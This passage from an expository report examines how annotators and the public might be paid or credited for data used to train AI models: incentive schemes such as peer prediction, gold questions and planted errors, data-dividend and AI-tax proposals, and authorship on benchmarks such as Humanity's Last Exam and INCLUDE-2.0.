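This does not stop the annotator with two accounts, because she is adding copies of her data rather than dividing it. Lee, Tang and colleagues suggest deleting duplicates before valuation and acknowledge that copying remains an open problem. Deleting duplicates is especially problematic for preference judgements, because two honest people who choose the same response to the same prompt leave identical records, and software can't tell agreement from copying. A vendor would do better to check that each account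 belongs to a different person.

### Following the crowd

Paying annotators for agreement can lead those with minority tastes to guess what the majority wants, and it can also lead those with ordinary tastes to hide their judgments. Suppose annotators mark responses as safe or unsafe, 90% of responses are safe, and each annotator reads a response correctly 80% of the time. If Amina thinks a response is unsafe, she has only a 31% chance of being right, and a colleague has a 38% chance of reading it the same way. If she is paid for agreement, she will earn more on average by marking it safe. If everyone reasons like this, every response gets marked safe and the developer learns nothing from the labels.

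*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) describes the same temptation for someone reviewing submissions that most colleagues will find acceptable. The temptation is strongest for rare problems, which are often the ones a developer most wants to hear about.

Some annotators may care more about how the model behaves than about their pay. A person who wants it to favour one political side could exaggerate her preferences to shift it further that way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research on "strategyproof" training, which is designed to make such exaggeration pointless but involves a trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the finished model.

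### Choosing the best-paid tasks

Annotators who can pick their tasks would look for those that raise their scores most. Supporters of paying by value want this, since it should direct people to the tasks that would improve the model most. Paying by Shapley value directs them only roughly, because it also pays people for repeating work that others have already done.

Suppose ten annotators choose among three topics. One person's judgements can teach the model everything it can learn about a topic, which is worth 12 points for the first topic, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. People who choose the same topic split its points equally. Nine annotators would end up on the first topic with 1.33 points each, one on the second with 2 points, and nobody on the third. Each of the nine would lose points by moving to the third topic, although the model needs only one of them on the first and would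 improve if another moved to the third. Leave-one-out pay would give someone a reason to move, but only because it would pay all nine nothing for staying.

Annotators also rarely know which topics a developer's test set contains, so they would have to guess. A developer that knows the topics could assign the tasks directly.

### Letting an AI do the judging

An annotator who copies her answers from an AI saves nearly all the effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies annotators who receive an AI's suggested answer and can either check it or submit it unchanged. It shows that paying for accuracy works less well as the AI gets better.

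Suppose checking an AI's answer takes an annotator 10 cents' worth of effort per task and catches every mistake. If the AI is wrong on one task in ten, checking improves one answer in ten, so the vendor has to pay at least $1 per correct answer to make it worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on one task in a hundred, the minimum is $10, and at one in a thousand it is $100. Yin, Su and Li prove that the required payment grows without limit as the AI gets more accurate, under any rule that rewards more accurate answers and depends only on accuracy. That includes spot checks with known answers and checks against other annotators. More elaborate bonus schedules slow the increase but don't stop it. A contribution score seems to have the same weakness, since it too depends only on the answers the annotator submits, and checking hardly changes the data or the model when the AI is nearly always right.

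Their solution is for the vendor to plant a wrong suggestion in a random fraction of tasks and pay a bonus if the annotator corrects it. If one task in twenty has a planted mistake and the bonus is a little over $2, she earns just over 10 cents per task on average by checking, however good the AI is.

This is easiest when the vendor supplies the AI. If annotators paste tasks into their own chatbot, the vendor has to find tasks that the chatbot gets wrong, which become rarer as models improve. The vendor also needs to know the right answers, which rules out most questions of taste.

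Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on opinion-survey and protein data, together with a method for choosing which items to label. The combination reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. But the annotators were simulated, and their effort followed the theory's formula.

### Waiting for an uncertain payment

A developer can calculate a contribution score only after training and testing a model, which may be long after the annotator did the work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the finished model's performance "an aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one annotator's effort. Developers mix her judgements with other people's and with AI-generated data, so the paper considers it nearly impossible to assess her reliably from the results alone. She also learns little from a late score, because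 by then she may be working on another project with different instructions.

Most people value uncertain pay less than certain pay with the same average. Economists often model this by assuming that satisfaction grows more slowly than income, for instance with its square root. Under that assumption, an even chance of $5 or $25 an hour averages $15 but is worth only as much to an annotator as a guaranteed $13.10 or so. To match a guaranteed $15, the vendor would have to raise the average to about $17.20. The scheme would also favour people with savings over people who live on each week's pay, because savings make both the delay and the risk easier to bear.

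Bonuses for quality or speed can arrive much sooner. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a scheme that totalled annotators' scores daily. The top 25% of those whose work passed the quality checks received 1.5 times the base daily salary. Scores depended on whether the work needed revision and on how quickly each person finished compared with a colleague doing the same task. The purpose was to measure how long people take, so the scheme is a real example of ranked pay, but it did not test whether ranked pay improves judgements.

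### Questions with known answers

Many labelling projects mix in gold-standard questions, whose answers the vendor already knows, and base bonuses on the results. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this with 90 workers on the research platform Prolific. Each worker chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right.

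For the gold questions, the researchers picked pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99% sure of the answer. Half the workers saw these pairs looking like any others, and the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response. The table shows workers' accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

| Type of gold question | Workers who got both right | Workers who missed at least one |
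|---|---|---|
| Looked like an ordinary question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Told workers which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden questions separated careful workers from careless ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points rather than 7. With 45 workers in each half and only seven pairs per worker, this difference could easily be chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because every worker was offered it.

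Gold questions need a clear right answer, so they measure annotators' care better than their taste. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred, because annotators may learn to recognise a small set and answer only those carefully.

### Paying people for matching their colleagues

Peer prediction pays annotators based on how their answers compare with other people's, under rules designed to reward honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a version for comparisons. For example, Amina says whether response X is better than Y, Ben says whether a third response, Z, is better than Y, and Carla says whether Z is better than X. Amina earns a bonus if her answer matches Ben's and pays a penalty if it matches Carla's.

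The rule works because an honest answer from Amina helps to predict Ben's and Carla's. If she finds X better than Y, then Y is probably weak and X is probably strong, so Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. Suppose the responses have a true order of quality, every order is equally likely beforehand, and each annotator compares a pair correctly 90% of the time. When Amina honestly answers yes, Ben also says yes 61% of the time and Carla 39% of the time. With a bonus and penalty of $1 each, Amina earns an average of 21 cents by being honest and loses an average of 21 cents by lying. Clicking at random earns her nothing on average. If all three agree to say yes every time, they also earn nothing, because the bonus and penalty cancel out. A vendor would add these amounts to a base wage so that nobody ends up owing money.

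Honesty is Amina's best choice only if she expects the others to be honest. Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on recorded data about people's tastes in sushi and music, and found that it gave a stronger incentive for honest reports than for misreports. Because they calculated the payments from existing data, the test doesn't show how paid workers would have behaved.

Paying annotators for simple agreement is also safer with comparisons than with safe and unsafe labels. Chen, Feng and colleagues ask annotators to rank several items and pay each annotator according to how many pairs she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen colleague. Before reading the responses, nobody has reason to expect one to be better than another. If Amina then finds X better, that is evidence that a colleague will too, so an honest answer is more likely to match than a dishonest one. In the earlier example, annotators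 knew that 90% of responses were safe, and this outweighed the evidence from their own reading.

Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that honest ranking raises an annotator's chance of reaching any given level of pay, not just her average pay. Vendors often pay a bonus above some threshold, and a rule that makes honesty best for average pay may not make it best for reaching that threshold. A year earlier, in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) had found that no existing method offered this stronger guarantee without strong assumptions. They designed one that does for questions with two possible answers. Chen, Feng and colleagues tested their rule on simulated rankings and the same kind of sushi data, again without paying anyone.

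Both comparison methods assume that annotators see noisy versions of the same underlying ranking. They reward careful reading when annotators make independent mistakes, but not when annotators have different preferences.

### Checking people against themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing an annotator some of the same pairs twice and paying her partly for consistency. They model a careless annotator as one who answers some tasks by flipping a coin. On a pair where 75% of people, experts included, would choose response A, an annotator who always takes care agrees with an expert 62.5% of the time, and one who takes care on only 80% of tasks agrees 60% of the time. An inspector would need a great many checks to tell them apart. On three of four real preference datasets, the researchers estimate that even an ideal expert inspector would need to check 100 to 500 judgements per annotator.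 If a careful person repeats her answer 95% of the time, the two annotators' consistency rates are 95% and 86%, a gap that is much easier to detect.

The study also compares two ways to turn such checks into pay: a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. A strategic annotator facing a threshold does just enough to be fairly sure of passing, and more checks let her leave a smaller margin. Adding checks therefore brings the developer closer to the result it would get by observing quality directly, but much faster under steadily rising pay than under a bonus. With 100 times as many checks, the shortfall from that result is roughly 100 times smaller under steadily rising pay and 14 times smaller under a bonus. These results come from theory and recorded judgements, and nobody has yet been paid under the contracts in the study.

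Real annotators can be careless in ways the model doesn't include. For example, someone who always picks the shorter response without reading it will be perfectly consistent.

### Rewards for influence and auctions

In 2019, Adam Richardson, Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Boi Faltings proposed paying people who contribute data to a regression model by their data's influence on its loss. Their payments also encouraged contributors to submit good data early. That suits a developer who wants data quickly, but it pays annotators less for the same work if they receive a task late in the project.

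Auctions would let annotators compete on price. In a standard second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them, because the winner's own bid does not set the price. *VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) adapts this idea to buying training data, but its sellers are four language models rather than people. Each model writes a response and declares its quality, which the paper assumes is proportional to the response's length. The buyer takes the two best responses and pays both sellers the amount set by the second-best.

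The second-best seller is therefore paid according to its own declaration, which undermines the honesty the auction is supposed to produce. If quality means length, human writers would pad their answers. Zhang and Duan did not test this; they simulated the auction with existing GPT-4 ratings and assumed that sellers report truthfully. With a quarter of the data, a model trained on the auctioned responses did better than one trained on ordinary preference data. With more data, the ordinary model did better unless they gave extra weight to pairs with a large difference in quality. Zhang and Duan attribute this to lost diversity, since the auction discards every response below the top two.

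### How each check treats a dissenter

The table shows how differently these checks treat the ten annotators from the earlier example, seven who prefer short answers and three who prefer long ones. In this example, the gold questions have clear answers unrelated to length, and honest annotators always get them right. The bonus and penalty are $1 each.

| Annotator | Agrees with a random colleague | Average bonus minus penalty | Repeats her own answer | Passes a gold question |
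|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven, answering honestly | 67% | +11 cents | 100% | 100% |
| One of the three, answering honestly | 22% | −19 cents | 100% | 100% |
| One of the three, clicking at random | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| One of the three, always picking the shorter answer unread | 78% | +19 cents | 100% | 50% |

Under both methods that compare annotators with their colleagues, an annotator who likes long answers earns the most by ignoring her own opinion and not reading the answers. Repeated questions don't penalise her for her opinion, but they also don't catch someone who answers by a fixed rule. Gold questions do catch that person, and they treat both kinds of honest annotator alike. A vendor that wanted honest opinions could pay a wage and check for care with both repeated and gold questions. It could add planted errors where annotators work from an AI's suggestions. None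 of these checks measures how much a judgement improves the model.

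## Data dividends: paying the public instead of the individual contributor

Annotators supply only part of the data behind a language model. Much of the rest comes from people who wrote web pages, books or code without expecting an AI company to train on their work, and no company could agree on a rate with each of them. A data dividend is a payment to such people as a group, either the public or a large class of people, from firms that profit from their data.

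A data dividend differs from a wage, which pays for work that the worker and the employer agreed on beforehand. A licence fee goes to the owner of a particular work, such as a newspaper archive, in return for permission to use it. A basic income goes to everyone wherever the money comes from, and its supporters usually justify it by need or citizenship. An equal data dividend can look the same to the person who receives it, but its supporters justify it as a return on data, and its size depends on how well AI companies do.

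### From data as labour to a Californian tax

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, trace related ideas to late-1990s schemes for tiny payments for web content. In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues asked, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, why companies treat data as "exhaust", a by-product they can simply collect, when it could count as work. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed "data unions" to help people get paid for it. Platforms such as MTurk already pay for data, but only for each new task. A dividend could also pay people for data they produce while doing something else, such as choosing a film, and for data they produced years ago.

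Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, took up the idea in February 2019, when he said that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data", but he gave few details. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians* (2019) described three possible forms: direct payments to people who let companies sell their information, a tax whose proceeds go to consumers, and a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a share of the state's oil money. In Forbes' *California Wants To Copy Alaska And Pay People A ‘Data Dividend’*, Ioana Marinescu, an economist who has studied Alaska's fund, pointed out that Alaskans get equal amounts because the oil belongs equally to all of them, but one person's data may be worth more than another's.

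A group of researchers that included Vincent responded with a detailed plan. They circulated it in 2020 as the California Data Dividends Working Group's *Data Dividends Working Paper* and published the final version in 2021 as the Berggruen Institute's *A Data Dividend that Works*. They argue that policy should treat data as "our data" rather than "my data" because each person's data gets its value from being combined with other people's. They compare one person's data to a seam that a factory worker sews on a shirt, since nobody would buy the seam without the shirt.

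The plan's main element is a tax on firms' revenue from California, at rates that rise with the number of Californians whose data a firm stores. A car dealership that uses data to schedule repairs would pay nothing, while a large social network would pay a lot. The group chose to tax revenue instead of profit because such firms often put growth ahead of profit. It considered four ways to spend the money and recommended two, public services and savings accounts for newborns. It did not recommend equal cash payments or "meritocratic" ones based on each person's measured contribution. It warned that estimating the value of individuals' data could create new inequalities.

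### Turning influence scores into payments

That warning drew on the simulation in a 2019 paper by Vincent and colleagues. They used ten standard datasets, on subjects such as income, credit, heart disease, spam and product reviews, with between 242 and about 420,000 training examples each. They calculated how much each person behind a dataset would get from a shared fund if payments followed the influence of their data.

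They trained two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and support vector machines, on nine of the datasets, and a neural network on the tenth, a set of clothing pictures. They used influence functions to estimate how much removing each example would change a model's test loss. To check the estimates, they removed examples from a random sample of 100 per dataset and retrained. The average correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.93 for logistic regression, 0.63 for support vector machines and 0.24 for the neural network. For the neural network's 50 most influential examples, the correlation was 0.79. The estimates were therefore least accurate for ordinary examples in the neural network, the model most like those that AI companies sell.

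Influence scores can be negative, and Vincent and colleagues assumed that nobody would have to pay into the fund for harmful data. They tried four rules for turning scores into payments:

- **Shift.** Subtract the lowest score from everyone's score, so that the lowest becomes zero, and pay in proportion to the results.
- **Absolute value.** Drop the minus signs before applying the shift rule. Harmful data then earns money too, because it can alert a developer to a wrong label or an unusual case.
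- **Clipping.** Pay nothing for negative scores, and pay in proportion to positive ones.
- **Bands.** Pay people with a median score or higher twice as much as people below the median.

The table applies these rules to an invented example in which four people share $240.

| Rule | Score of −4 | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | $0 | $60 | $75 | $105 |
| Absolute value | $120 | $0 | $30 | $90 |
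| Clipping | $0 | $0 | $60 | $180 |
| Bands | $40 | $40 | $80 | $80 |

The person with the most harmful data gets half the fund under the absolute value rule and nothing under shift or clipping.

Vincent and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 100 when one person gets everything. For comparison, the index was 39.1 for incomes in the United States and 25.9 in Finland. When each person supplied one example, the shift rule produced low values throughout. Absolute value and clipping produced much higher values, sometimes around 80. In the income dataset, a small group of people got 25 to 50 times the average payment.

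The shift rule gives such equal results because it subtracts the lowest score from every score, so one very low score can add the same large amount to everyone else's. If 999 people have scores between −1 and 1 and one person has a score of −100, the 999 end up with between 99 and 101 each. Vincent and colleagues found very little difference between this rule and a fixed payment per example, which requires no scores.

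Fixed payments per example did not guarantee equality between people, however. In the Yelp and Amazon datasets, one person could write many reviews, so the most active reviewers received a large share of the fund. When the researchers added up each person's scores before applying the shift rule, the Gini index fell to 1.6 or less, but someone who wrote hundreds of reviews then received about as much as someone who wrote one.

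Three datasets recorded people's age and sex, and one also recorded race. Averaged across pairs of groups, the lower-paid group's median payment was 24% of the higher-paid group's under clipping, 56% under absolute value, 70% under bands and about 100% under shift. In the income dataset, the median man got 2.5 times as much as the median woman under absolute value. Estimation error is an unlikely explanation for these gaps, because the comparisons used logistic regression, for which the influence estimates were most accurate. People can't change their age or sex to earn more, so Vincent and colleagues question whether it makes sense to call one person's data more meritorious than another's.

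They tried bands for two reasons. Bands cap inequality, since a fund that pays half the people twice as much as the other half has a Gini index of about 17. Bands also limit the damage from a wrong score, which can at most halve or double someone's payment. Paying the upper band only 1.1 times as much would limit that damage further. Bands produce smaller gaps between groups than the 70% figure suggests. If 51% of men and 49% of women are in the upper band, the median man gets twice as much as the median woman, but the average payments differ by only about 1%.

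The simulation covered simple classification, with no language models or preference judgements, and it did not specify the size of the fund. Vincent and colleagues note that a very unequal dividend could still reduce income inequality if the largest payments went to poor people.

### Exact shares for simple predictions

*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) showed that exact Shapley values are practical to compute for some simple prediction methods. Suppose a shop decides whether to send a customer an offer by following what the majority of similar customers did. A correct prediction earns $100, a wrong one costs $500, and the shop does nothing if there is a tie. If two past customers' records support the correct prediction and one supports the wrong one, the shop earns $100. The Shapley values are $150 for each of the two correct records and −$200 for the third.

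The calculation is fast because records that point the same way are interchangeable, so the computer needs to consider only how many of each kind arrived before a given record. Bax also derived a fast method for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Neither shortcut works for a language model, because no two people's writing is interchangeable in this way.

When organisations collect data from many people, Bax uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for groups that join as a block. It averages over every order in which the groups could arrive and every order of the members within a person's own group. If one firm had collected the −$200 record and one of the $150 records, the firm's total would rise from −$50 to $0, and the remaining customer's share would fall from $150 to $100 because the other two people's data came through the same firm.

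Bax warns that paying for data could increase inequality, because the most valuable data is likely to come from people who represent big-spending groups. In the American Action Forum's *A Dive Into Digital Dividends*, Will Rinehart also objected that individual payments would favour the wealthy. People who guard their privacy might contribute less data, and Bax suggests that companies may have to pay them more to get a representative sample.

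In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) returned to the problems with meritocratic payments. They observed that researchers and policymakers were interested in paying people by the value of their data but had little guidance on how the definition of value would affect the outcome. The earlier simulation had shown how much the conversion rule alone could matter.

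### Who would pay, and on what

More recent proposals drop individual scores and differ mainly in how they raise the money. *The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) would charge a small fee for every word an AI writes. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, would take half the shares of large AI companies. The same month, Vincent (2026) proposed a tax on earnings from AI capabilities that a company can't trace to fairly acquired data.

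| Proposal | Who pays | What the charge falls on | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California working group | Firms that store many Californians' data | Revenue from California | Californians, through public services and savings accounts |
| Raghavan and Schneier | Organisations with over $10 million in annual revenue, and all foreign providers | AI output, from $0.001 a word | US adults, in equal shares |
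| Sanders | Companies with over $200 million in annual AI sales | Half of their shares | People in the US, through payments and public services |
| Vincent | Companies that profit from highly capable AI | Earnings they can't trace to fairly acquired data | National funds, or ideally a global one |

In the essay that accompanied the plan, Schneier and Raghavan estimated that the fee would bring in "a couple hundred dollars per person" each year. A $200 dividend would require companies to generate 200,000 words a year per recipient, or about 550 a day. The fee depends on the text's length, not its value, so a 1,000-word letter would cost $1 and a million words of code and notes from an AI agent would cost $1,000.

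A product would be exempt only if all the data it used was private and the creators had explicitly agreed to AI training. A company that licensed 99% of its data would therefore pay as much per word as one that licensed none. In *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers as the Ones Who Pay*, the National Taxpayers Union objects to data taxes in general because of their cost to consumers. If AI companies passed on the whole fee, heavy users of AI would pay for everyone else's dividends.

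### A public stake in AI companies

Under Sanders's bill, each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company, so an investor's 10% stake would shrink to 5%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm* had made a scholarly case for a similar one-time tax, partly because AI firms had trained on copyrighted works without permission. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also argues from data, saying that people's books, code and conversations are a public resource, like oil in Alaska, and that the public should share in the wealth that comes from it.

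The tax would apply more broadly than this argument justifies, because it would also cover makers of chips for AI data centres and of advanced robots, some of which may never have trained a large model. The bill also aims for public control. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' own dividends, although he acknowledges that many of them are not profitable. The other shareholders would be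 entitled to the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Payments could also vary a lot from year to year. According to the bill, Alaska's fund paid $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive never to let these companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still bail them out with other money. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that directors with the same official goals would sit on the boards of rival firms and could lead them to coordinate. The bill bans such coordination, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) reports that Schneier and Nathan Sanders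 share the senator's goals but would rather have public institutions build and run their own AI models.

Even so, Stanciuc (2026) reports that 69% of Americans support making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. In June, Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but noted that President Trump had also discussed giving the public a stake in AI companies.

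### A tax on capability that a company can't explain

Vincent assumes that every powerful AI system draws heavily on data that people produced in common, such as Wikipedia, public code and click records. His tax would apply to a company's rents, roughly the profits beyond what it needs to stay in business. The government would presume that a share of these rents came from common data, and Vincent suggests 50% as a placeholder. Companies with more capable systems would need more evidence to reduce the tax.

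To lower its bill, a company would list its datasets, document how it acquired each one and show how much it used each in training. It would also vary the mix of data in experiments to show which datasets produced the capabilities in question. Independent auditors would review the evidence, public authorities would set the rules, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes.

In Vincent's example, an AI system earns $10 billion a year in rents. At a presumed share of 50%, the taxable base is $5 billion. If the company shows that half the data contribution came from licensed or otherwise fairly governed sources, the base falls to $2.5 billion.

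These sums are small when shared across the whole country. Even if the government took the entire $5 billion, each of about 340 million US residents would get about $15. With a base of $2.5 billion, each would get about $7, or less if the tax rate were below 100%. Paying everyone $1,000 a year from a 50% tax would require $680 billion in rents. The money is therefore better suited to public services than to cheques, unless many such systems pay the tax.

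The tax requires scores for a limited number of datasets instead of millions of people. Datasets are easier to test, but their contributions can still overlap. Suppose a company's licensed data alone would raise a model's score by 14 points, its public data alone by 12, and both together by 17. If the company may credit the licensed data with 14 of the 17 points, its $5 billion tax base falls to about $0.9 billion. If it may credit the licensed data with only the 5 points that the public data could not have supplied, the base is about $3.5 billion. The rules would have to specify the method, because a company would otherwise choose the one that gave it the lower tax.

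Vincent acknowledges that attribution will always be imperfect and that the scheme would fail if companies captured the auditors. He also wants rules to stop companies from avoiding their obligations. For example, text that one AI writes to train another should carry the same obligations as the data used to train the first. Otherwise a company could train a model on the public web, have it write a new dataset and describe that dataset as its own.

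### What annotators would get

An annotator living in the United States would get the same dividend as her neighbours. In Vincent's example, that is at most $15, or one hour's pay at the median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey. The $1,000 that Sanders's office promises would add about 4% to the income of someone who worked the survey's median hours at that wage all year.

An annotator in Nairobi would get nothing from any of the American schemes. Raghavan and Schneier defend paying only Americans by arguing that American data is the most valuable for models used in America, and that other countries can charge their own fees. This argument is weak when applied to annotation, because developers use Kenyan workers' judgements to train models that they sell to Americans. Vincent would prefer a global fund because the common data comes from all over the world, but $5 billion divided among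 8 billion people is only about 60 cents each.

Annotators also have a weaker claim to a dividend for their paid work than the public has for its unpaid contributions. They agreed to a price and received it, while most people whose writing trained the model never had the chance to set one. Annotators have the same claim as everyone else for their posts, photographs and code. If their pay was unfairly low, the direct remedy is a higher wage, since a dividend would spread the money over millions of people who did none of that work.

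Vincent's tax could still affect annotators' wages. Judgements that a company buys under contract would count as data it can account for, so hiring annotators could lower its tax bill and increase demand for their work. Auditors could also refuse to count data as fairly acquired if the people who made it earned too little. Vincent does not propose such a pay standard, and his examples of fair acquisition, a licence or a contract, would cover annotation on today's terms. Sanders's bill might also help, because it would direct the commission to promote worker welfare through its votes on company boards. It is unclear whether that would extend to people who work for a vendor abroad.

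### When equal payments are more accurate than scores

One argument for paying everyone the same is that individual scores are unreliable. Suppose that half of the contributors deserve $8 and half deserve $12, and that a developer's estimates are typically off by $4. Paying everyone $10 would be off by only $2, so equal payments would be more accurate than payments by score. If the estimates were typically off by only $1, payments by score would be more accurate. Equal payments are more accurate when the typical error in the estimates is larger than the typical difference between what a person deserves and the average.

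The errors are probably larger for the general public. One person's writing is a tiny part of a training set and has little measurable effect on the model. Trying to trace it would be expensive and, as Schneier and Raghavan point out, invasive. They add that paying people by how much they write would encourage "endless drivel". An equal dividend gives nobody a reason to write more.

Paying everyone equally still requires deciding how much to pay in total. Errors in individual scores tend to cancel out across a large population, but an error in the share of rents attributed to common data shifts everyone's payment in the same direction. If that share were 20% rather than 50% in Vincent's example, each resident could claim at most $6 rather than $15. No experiment has established either percentage.

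The argument also leads to a different conclusion for annotators, because a vendor can tell their work apart without contribution scores. It can record that one person worked 1,000 hours and another worked 10, or that a task required a medical degree. An equal dividend would ignore those differences, but an hourly rate for each kind of work accounts for them without scoring anyone's effect on the model. Annotators also need a reason to do new work. A nurse would get the same dividend whether she spent an afternoon marking dangerous answers or stayed at home, so a developer that wants her judgement still has to pay her for the afternoon.

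## Credit that is not money: authorship, acknowledgement and records of origin

Credit is public recognition that a particular person made something, such as a name in a paper's list of authors or a line in its acknowledgements. Unlike a dividend, credit records what each person did, and it may or may not come with a payment.

Credit also doesn't have to sum to the total improvement, as Shapley values do. If three annotators submit identical judgements that raise accuracy by 12 points, each gets a Shapley value of 4. But each can truthfully say that her judgements alone would have produced all 12 points, and this remains true if a fourth annotator submits the same judgements. Readers' attention is limited, though, and few will reach the 900th name on a list.

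People without a contribution score can also receive credit, including those whose work goes into tests rather than training data. Several of the best-documented schemes for naming contributors are for tests.

### Prizes and author lists

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, offered its contributors both money and credit. The Center for AI Safety's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, had a deadline of 1 November 2024. It offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000. Anyone with at least one accepted question could become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher.

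Under these rules, someone with a single brilliant question could win $5,000 and appear near the end of the list, far below someone who won much less for many good questions. One contributor reports on a personal page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, having 14 questions accepted and winning $500 in total, or about $36 a question. The contributor adds that sharing the author list with the mathematician Richard Stanley lowered their Erdős number to 3. This number counts the co-authorship steps between a person and the mathematician Paul Erdős, and mathematicians treat it as a half-serious honour. Only 550 questions could win a prize, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned their authors credit but no money.

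*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) names everyone on its opening pages, under separate headings for organisers, dataset contributors, late contributors and auditors. In January 2026, Nature published a later version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), with only three entries in the byline: the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the "HLE Contributors Consortium". The nearly 1,000 contributors are named at the end, so a normal citation mentions none of them. They can still point to their names in Nature, and some employers have noticed. Texas A&M University (2026), for example, ran a news story about the exam that singled out Tung Nguyen, who teaches computer science there and helped write and refine questions.

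Some volunteer projects have shorter author lists. Cohere For AI asked people fluent in languages other than English to write examples for an open multilingual model and to review each other's work (*about aya*, 2023). According to Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024), the project took a year and involved 3,000 researchers in 119 countries. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the data, has 33 authors, or roughly one for every 90 participants. A project can give credit elsewhere, but academic employers give the most weight to authorship.

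### A choice between money and authorship

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, asked contributors to choose. Their benchmark tests AI models' knowledge of particular regions with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams. People who supplied questions that were not already public could either take a payment or become co-authors of the paper. The payment for up to 2,000 questions was

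payment = N × (r + b) × m

Here N is the number of questions and r is a base rate that rises with N. The bonus b is 5 cents if the contributor had to parse the exam by hand, and zero otherwise. The multiplier m is 1.05 for questions on one or two subjects and 1.10 for a wider range. The table shows what a contributor would earn for single-subject questions that needed no parsing.

| Questions supplied | Base rate | Payment |
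|---|---|---|
| 300 | $0.50 | $157.50 |
| 500 | $0.50 | $262.50 |
| 501 | $0.60 | $315.63 |
| 2,000 | $0.70 | $1,470 |
| 3,000 | $0.70 for the first 2,000, then a flat $50 | $1,520 |

The 501st question is worth $53 because it raises the rate for all the others, while each question beyond the 2,000th earns 5 cents. The scheme also favours people whose languages have plenty of exams. The finished benchmark contains 24,102 questions in Persian but only 152 in Esan, a Nigerian language. Someone who could find only 152 questions would not reach the lowest tier that pays.

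Authorship has no such scale. After 11 lead authors, the paper lists more than 30 other people alphabetically by first name. These are probably the contributors who chose authorship over payment, in which case readers can't tell whether someone supplied 300 questions or 3,000. One person may have given up $157.50 for a place on the list and another $1,520.

The choice between payment and authorship also tends to separate people by what they can afford. A doctoral student may gain more from a publication than from a few hundred dollars, while a schoolteacher with rent to pay would probably take the money and lose the credit for the same work. Authors normally take some responsibility for what a paper claims, which is a reason not to make every contributor an author. But an acknowledgement carries no such responsibility, and thanking the paid contributors by name would cost almost nothing.

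### What participants in two workshop projects wanted

Two other projects paid people and gave them a larger role than annotators usually have. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, followed Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation, for eight months in 2024. One of its projects set out to write 2,000 Hindi prompts to test how safely AI models handle hate and sex-related crimes. The 23 contributors, who included social workers, journalists and psychologists, wrote the prompts in six 90-minute online workshops.

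Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, regardless of how many prompts they wrote. This was roughly ten times the usual rate for such work in India. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so at the end it shared out the remaining money according to how many workshops each person had attended. This raised the pay for a workshop from 1,800 to 2,732 rupees.

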